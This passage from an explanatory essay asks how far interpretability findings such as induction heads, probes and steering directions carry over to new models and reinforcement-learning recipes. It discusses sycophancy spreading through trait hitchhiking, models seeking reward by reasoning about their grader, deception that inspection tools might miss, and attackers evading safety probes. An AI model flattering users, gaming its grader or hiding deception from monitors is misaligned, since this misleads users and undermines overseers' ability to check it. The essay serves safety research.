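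A predicate that replaces the date with a real change in how networks are trained is harder to dismiss. Suppose a network counts as *scriptish* if people wrote most of its training text and it has induction heads, or if models wrote most of the text and it has none. This predicate also fits the networks in which researchers first found the heads, and it might be the right one to project, because the source of the text could affect what a network learns. Patterns do sometimes break in this way. Koepke and colleagues found that language models' similarity to an image model stopped rising with ability on reasoning benchmarks once they included newer models.

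### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a mechanism appears in all of k independent runs of one recipe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Runs, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on the failure rate | A study with this many runs of a recipe |
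|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Bali and colleagues, 12-layer models |
| 9 | 28% | Trott, each size of Pythia |
| 50 | 6% | Bali and colleagues, smaller models |
| 299 | 1% | |

The bound is a cautious limit, not a best guess. If you start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after k clean runs the chance that the next run lacks the mechanism is 1/(k + 2), which is 14% after five runs and 2% after fifty. Pooling the 36 runs that Trott examined would lower the bound to 8%, but this assumes that the failure rate is the same at all four sizes, which is itself a generalisation about size.

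These figures apply only to further runs of the same recipe. When we generalise to other recipes, fifty seeds of one recipe count as a single sample, so k = 1 and the bound is 95%. Even that is too generous, because nobody picked the recipe at random. When Bali and colleagues changed the optimiser, attention heads became more alike across seeds, which more runs with the old optimiser could not have revealed.

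### Which class does a new model belong to?

If you instead count how often a mechanism appears across many recipes, the probability you assign to finding it in a new model depends on which class you put the model in. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose a laboratory plans a language model that mixes attention with another kind of layer and learns mostly by reinforcement learning. Researchers have found induction heads in most of the language models they have checked, but they may have checked two mixed-architecture models trained mostly by reinforcement learning. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. However, narrower classes have fewer members, and the class that fits the new model exactly contains only that model.

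As Trott notes, cognitive science has long over-represented English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Interpretability has a similar bias. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that the training data of well-documented models is often at least 90% English, yet researchers describe their findings as applying to language models in general. How laboratories choose their training recipes adds a further bias.

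A larger sample of released models would have the same biases. A causal explanation of a regularity would help. If experiments showed that induction heads depend only on depth and on repetition in the training data, you could classify a planned model by those two properties and ignore its other features. Larger size, reinforcement learning, new architectures and training text written by models are the changes especially likely to test such explanations.

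### Larger models and other model families

Much of the recent evidence concerns probes and steering directions. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from a network's activations. A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does. To move a probe or direction from a small model to a large one, researchers run the same text through both models, fit a linear map between the two sets of activations, and apply the map to the probe or direction. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes this method for steering large models with directions found in smaller ones of the same family.

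Transfer between models of different sizes has worked well but unevenly. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to a model with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Directions that make a model answer in another language transferred from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to a 9-billion-weight one almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that makes a small Qwen3 model express fewer doubts and write less, and mapped it to models of other sizes. It had the same effect at every size tested, from 1.7 billion weights to 235 billion.

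In the same work, a tool for reading activations did less well. It describes a model's activations in words and then rebuilds them from the description. On the small model, the rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variation, but on models with 8 and 30 billion weights they kept only 33% to 39%. Researchers might therefore be able to steer a large model with a borrowed direction before they can read its activations well with this kind of tool.

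Probes can also transfer between model families. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred them between six models from four companies or institutes, using a rotation fitted on 600 ordinary sentences. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as recognising unsafe requests, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the new model.

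Probes for sycophancy, which had to predict whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user, did much worse. The score of one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This was partly because the models often gave in on different prompts, so a probe that correctly predicted one model's behaviour would be wrong about another's. How a model will respond to a prompt depends on the model, unlike whether the prompt is unsafe, and many safety questions are about how a model will respond.

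All these transfers require activations from the new model, so none of them predicts what an untrained model will contain. They support the more modest generalisation that a linear map between two related models will usually preserve many useful directions. The scale and direction of the effect still have to be measured. *VERS*, for example, tuned the steering strength separately for each model.

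### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Most of the evidence about induction heads comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Laboratories usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) note in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the computation laboratories devote to reinforcement learning is growing rapidly.

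Short runs of reinforcement learning seem to leave most features in place. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature kept the same direction. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers, and the ones that grew mainly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps. Adding those directions to the original model reproduced about 80% of the improvement.

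Most of that improvement came from putting answers in the format the grader expected. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format also rose, from 30% to 41%. So the finding that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities may hold for short runs but become less accurate as training continues.

Studies of attention heads report larger changes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes heads that contributed almost nothing before post-training but became critical afterwards. It contrasts this with earlier work on a different task, where fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing mechanisms. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning strengthened features tied to the prompt. Earlier researchers had studied fully trained models and found reasoning features that follow the wider discourse,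 so someone who knew only that result could easily have predicted the wrong features.

These findings can all be true. Training could preserve the directions that represent things while changing which heads use them, much as the residual stream was more stable than the heads in Bali and colleagues' comparison of seeds. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) fits this account. Its steering vectors, trained by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical performance, mostly still helped when transferred between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of a model.

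The changes may be greater when networks are trained only by reinforcement learning. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compared small recurrent networks trained on the same decision task, some with rewards and others with correct answers. The reward-trained networks consistently developed oscillating activity, especially for ambiguous inputs. A wider spread of starting weights greatly increased these oscillations but barely affected the other networks. Changing the objective can therefore alter both the mechanism and how much it depends on the starting weights.

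### New architectures and text written by models

A claim about attention heads can't apply to a network that has none, but a claim about directions in activation space at least makes sense in most architectures. The agreement between Pythia's features and Mamba's suggests that some claims about directions hold in more than one architecture.

Newer designs often mix the two kinds of layer. One of Alpman and Altun's six models, Qwen3.5-9B, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet. Arora and colleagues did not settle how DeltaNet performs retrieval. The high scores for transferred probes are encouraging, but they are medians over 30 ordered pairs of models, and only ten of those pairs include Qwen3.5-9B. The median could stay high even if probes transferred badly to and from that model. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open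 problems.

Training text is changing too, because models now write some of it. Whether a mechanism still forms depends on whether the new text keeps the property that produces it. Karkada and colleagues' derivation implies that models should still arrange the months in a circle if model-written text keeps the seasonal pattern in how words occur together. Induction heads should still form if the text repeats itself enough. Mechanisms for rare words are probably more at risk. If a model slightly underestimates how common a rare word is, it will use the word less often, and the next model will have fewer examples to learn from.

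An experiment could check these predictions from causal accounts. Researchers could keep the amount of training text fixed, replace a growing share of it with model-written text, and train several seeds at each share. The results would show directly whether "scriptish" is an idle invention.

Training on model-written text also makes agreement between networks weaker evidence. Suppose ten laboratories train on text from the same older model, and all ten new models represent some concept in the same way. They could have picked up that shared representation from patterns in the older model's text. The ten models would then be no more independent than the *Anolis* lizards.

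### Mechanisms predicted before anyone looked

A prediction made in advance is a good test of whether a pattern is projectible, because nobody can adjust the description to fit the result. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth existed with a proboscis long enough to pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues write that AI researchers rarely make such predictions before training, with the scaling laws for loss as a notable exception.

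The few existing cases have mixed results. Karkada and colleagues' theory correctly predicted that historical years would lie along a rippled open curve. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derived the prediction that reinforcement learning should move from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well. In a small grid world, performance improved in sudden steps, and a measure of the network's complexity rose at the same points.

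Alpman and Altun suspected that some probes transferred badly because they relied on directions that the 600 sentences barely covered. If so, probes that relied less on those directions should have kept more of their performance, but the correlation was 0.01. More flexible maps matched the two models' activations more closely than a plain rotation did, yet they transferred probes less well. Both results contradicted reasonable expectations, so a plausible causal story that nobody has tested is a weak reason for extending a finding to a new recipe.

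Other forecasts start from the early part of a training run. Yuchen et al. (2026) report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the final change in a model's weights can be extrapolated from a short initial period of reinforcement learning. Across 13 language models and 10 training algorithms, the method kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. It can save computation, but it forecasts only the weights, so you would still have to work out which mechanisms they contain.

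### A conditional prediction about reinforcement learning

Some researchers hope to predict which traits reinforcement learning will favour, a trait being any measurable property of a model's answers or activations. Soubki and colleagues start from an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Let s be the trait score of an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the scores themselves don't change, the average trait level T changes by

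ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose a model gives each of four answers with probability 25%, and two of them flatter the user. After one training step, the probabilities of the flattering answers are 35% and 25%, and those of the others are 25% and 15%. Dividing each new probability by the old one gives ω values of 1.4, 1, 1 and 0.6. The covariance between ω and flattery is 0.1, which equals the rise in flattery from 50% to 60%. This could have happened even if the grader rewarded only correct answers, as long as those happened to be flattering more often. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. In small language models, their estimates closely followed the measured changes in a form of sycophancy.

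This equation is an identity, so it holds for any training step. But calculating ω requires the model from after the step, so you can't use the equation alone to predict which traits will spread. When the trait is a direction inside the network, its meaning may also shift during training, which adds a second term. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on internal features by training only the later layers, which kept the measured features fixed.

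A forecast needs a claim about which traits will go with high reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes one. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures on a trait quantitatively. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that.

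An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why this might happen. If a million practice attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practised in all of them. If they are spread over a thousand environments, each local trick can be practised in only about a thousand attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can still improve in all million. In the toy model, reward-seeking becomes more common as environments become more varied, provided it gives an advantage in skill on average and carries over between environments at least as well as the local tricks do. *Physics of RL* lists several of its own unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeking model at all.

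This has the form of a useful conditional generalisation. The condition is stated in terms of properties that could make the difference, such as variety and transfer, rather than the year or the company, so you could apply it to a training recipe nobody has run if you could measure those properties first. But it predicts traits, and two models could both seek reward through different circuits.

A simpler claim, that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward, already has an apparent exception. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that models from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The conditional version could still hold if Olmo's training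 was less varied, or if reward-seeking gave it no advantage. But unless someone measures these things, the conditions would work like the excuses of Lange's runner, who adds a new one after each failure.

The starting model may be another condition. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrate how a pattern that is already common can grow faster because the model practises it more. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats a model's initial patterns as one influence on the result of training. Two laboratories could therefore use equally varied training and still get different results if they started from different models.

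### Why not inspect each new model?

Regularities across present models matter even though researchers can look inside each new model once it exists, because a laboratory has to decide whether to start a training run, and how to contain the model during it, before there is anything to inspect. Biderman and colleagues also want researchers to be able to correct a run that is going wrong and eventually to design training that produces the properties they want, both of which require expectations about what a training recipe will do.

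Inspection also relies on regularities. A sparse autoencoder is useful only if the network represents features as directions, and a probe is useful only if the direction it learned from labelled examples means the same thing on other text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) shows that one such assumption, that a model uses any direction a probe can read, can be wrong. A trained probe could identify concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, but steering at the early layers had no effect. How well the concept lined up with the step that turns activations into output was a better predictor. In Pythia models, the correlation between this measure and the effect of steering rose from 0.42 at 160 million weights to 0.86 at 6.9 billion.

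Assumptions matter most when a search finds nothing. If a tool that worked on older models finds no sign of deception in a new one, the model may be honest, or it may represent deception in a way the tool can't detect. Researchers can partly check this by training a known trait into a copy of the new model and seeing whether the tool finds it, though this assumes that a planted trait resembles one that arose on its own. Inspection still requires an assumption about how the tool works, but that is a smaller assumption than one about what the model contains, and researchers can test part of it.

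### How far typical safety claims project

The claims that people make about the safety of future models differ greatly in how far the evidence supports them.

| Claim | How far it projects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer with one layer can't form the standard induction circuit | To every network that meets the assumptions | A different mechanism could do the same job |
| A mechanism found in 50 out of 50 runs will form again | To new seeds of the same recipe, with a failure rate probably below 6% | Any change of recipe |
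| A probe for unsafe prompts will work on the next model | Fairly well, across several families, after fitting a map | Attackers who adapt to the probe |
| A steering direction from a small model will work in a large one | Often, within a family, after fitting a map | Some directions fail |
| More varied reinforcement learning will favour reward-seeking | To recipes that meet the stated conditions | The conditions are hard to measure in advance |
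| A probe for sycophancy will predict the next model's behaviour | Poorly | Models give in on different prompts |
| This model has no mechanism for deceiving people, so its successor won't either | Hardly at all | One network, and possibly a blind tool |

The first claim is the safest, but it rules out only one way of performing a task. Finding that a model lacks the standard circuit for continuing repeated text would not assure a laboratory that the model can't do it.

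The third claim depends on who is writing the prompts, because a probe's average performance on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to its performance against someone searching for exceptions. Alpman and Altun let an attacker try 20 variations of a prompt to get past the probe. With the alarm set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the transferred probe caught 50% of the attacks, compared with 83% for a probe trained on the new model.

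Even the second claim may be too weak for some purposes. A failure rate of 6% would be acceptable for a study of grammar but not for a mechanism meant to keep a powerful model from causing serious harm. To lower the bound to 1%, a laboratory would need 299 runs without a failure, but it may train its largest model only once. For models of that size, the assurance has to come from an explanation of why the mechanism forms, tested on many smaller models and then checked on the large one.
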